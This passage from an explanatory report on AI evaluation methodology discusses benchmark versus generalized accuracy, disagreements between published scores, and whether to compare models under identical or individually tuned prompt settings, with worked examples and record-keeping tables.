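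The verdict is then "undetermined" rather than "unsupported", because the customer no longer knows what a fair test would have found. The customer could ask the laboratory for the limit or look in the item-level file for answers that stop mid-sentence. If there are none, Y's limit wasn't too low, and the customer only needs to find out whether X's was.

### These questions or similar ones

Y got more of the 288 questions right than X in these runs, but the customer wants to know whether Y would also do better on other questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all the similar questions that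 the test could have included "generalized accuracy".

Benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, so its uncertainty comes only from variation in the model's answers. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it also accounts for the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who doesn't specify which accuracy is being compared could therefore reach either conclusion from the same data.

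The standard error of 2.6 points in the invented example is for generalized accuracy. With one attempt per question, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation in the answers. Repeated attempts would separate the two. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, and tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

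Neither measure covers questions unlike those in the test. If the customer's work involves contracts and the 288 questions are about chemistry, even a precise result may be irrelevant.

### How often published scores disagree

Public results rarely let readers check one evaluator against another. In Evaluation Cards, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from a single source, which leaves about 900 with more than one. Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 groups of results across organisations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

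To apply the threshold, the software first averages each reporter's scores if there are several. It then calculates

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the metric's scale − bottom of the scale)

and flags the group if the result is above 0.05. This means a gap of more than five points for a percentage, or more than 0.45 for a rating from 1 to 10.

The threshold is the same for a test with 100 questions and a test with 10,000. Suppose two organisations test the same model on separate random samples of 200 questions, and its true score is 70%. Their results will differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time by chance. With 1,000 questions each, this happens less than 2% of the time. With 10,000 each, the software would not flag a three-point difference, even though it would be more than four standard errors and therefore clear evidence that something had changed.

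If both organisations use the same questions, chance differences are smaller because only the model's answers vary. Even so, Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score could vary by up to six points between runs. Some of the 94 gaps may therefore be noise, and the 87 groups below the threshold may include real disagreements.

Other gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. If the questions were the same, the model or the set-up must have differed. Hugging Face reports 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can confuse benchmarks with similar names, which would create false disagreements.

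The share of disagreements also depends on the denominator. Just over half of the 181 groups are flagged, but only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter have a flagged difference, probably because many reporters used different metrics and the software had nothing to compare. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often evaluators disagree, but the examples show that a buyer shouldn't combine scores from different sources without checking the records.

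### Identical settings or each model's best

Evaluators disagree about whether a fair comparison gives every model the same settings or the settings that suit it best. The International Network's guidance says the answer depends on the purpose. If the evaluator wants to know what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for it reveals little.

Identical settings make it harder for a developer to favour its own model, and they match what happens when a customer puts a new model into existing software. But they can also lead a test to measure whether a model can use the prompt format rather than whether it can answer the questions. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when Biderman and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When the prompt listed lettered options instead, it scored 26.5%, about as well as guessing.

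*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's standard prompts with four alternatives, using six models and seven benchmarks. With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by an average of 6% and the rankings changed on five benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which involves calculations from patients' notes, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 0.6 points when each model had its best prompt. Claude's lead is too small to mean much, but most of o3 Mini's lead came from the prompt.

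This looks like strong support for best settings, but the averages over all seven benchmarks suggest a simpler solution:

| Prompts | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompts | 70.9% | 64.8% | 6.1 points |
| The same method for both, asking for step-by-step reasoning | 72.7% | 69.4% | 3.3 points |
| Each model's best method | 73.2% | 69.8% | 3.4 points |

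Asking both models to reason gave almost the same gap as choosing the best method for each. The six models also ranked in the same order by average score in all three cases. HELM's original prompts had lowered the scores of models that didn't already reason before answering. In this study, using the same sensible method for every model removed most of the unfairness without separate tuning.

Best settings are easier to abuse, because an evaluator may try harder for one model than for another. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this with text embedding models. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings noticeably. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their worst could put any model in first place, including the one that had been last.

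Tuning on the test questions also inflates the score, even if the evaluator treats every model equally. The International Network recommends using separate questions for tuning and for the final result, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% for the final set as a starting point. If the customer in the invented example did this with the 288 questions, only about 58 to 86 would remain for the final result, and the standard error would rise to roughly five or six points. It would be better to tune on the 200 older questions, which the comparison already excludes, although a model that has memorised some of them could score well even with a poor prompt.

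Each approach requires different information in the record:

| Information | Identical settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Final settings | One full set, with any unavoidable exceptions, such as chat templates | A full set for each model |
| Origin of the prompt | Who wrote it, and which models they tried it on | Who tuned each model, and how |
| Effort | Not needed if nobody tuned the prompt | Number of settings tried and the budget for each model |
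| Questions used for tuning | None, or a list | A list, separate from the final test questions |
| Discarded settings | Any earlier common prompts | All of them, with scores and the reason for the final choice |
| Signs of a poor fit | Refusals, cut-off outputs and unreadable answers for each model | The same, plus each model's score with default settings |

Identical settings are the better default for a customer who won't tune the model, provided every model can follow the format and finish its answers. For a claim about the most a model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, it makes more sense to use each model's best settings, with the same tuning budget for each. Evaluators should report both when they have the resources. If the ranking is the same under both, the choice of settings doesn't affect the decision. If the ranking changes, the claim has to specify which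 settings it applies to.
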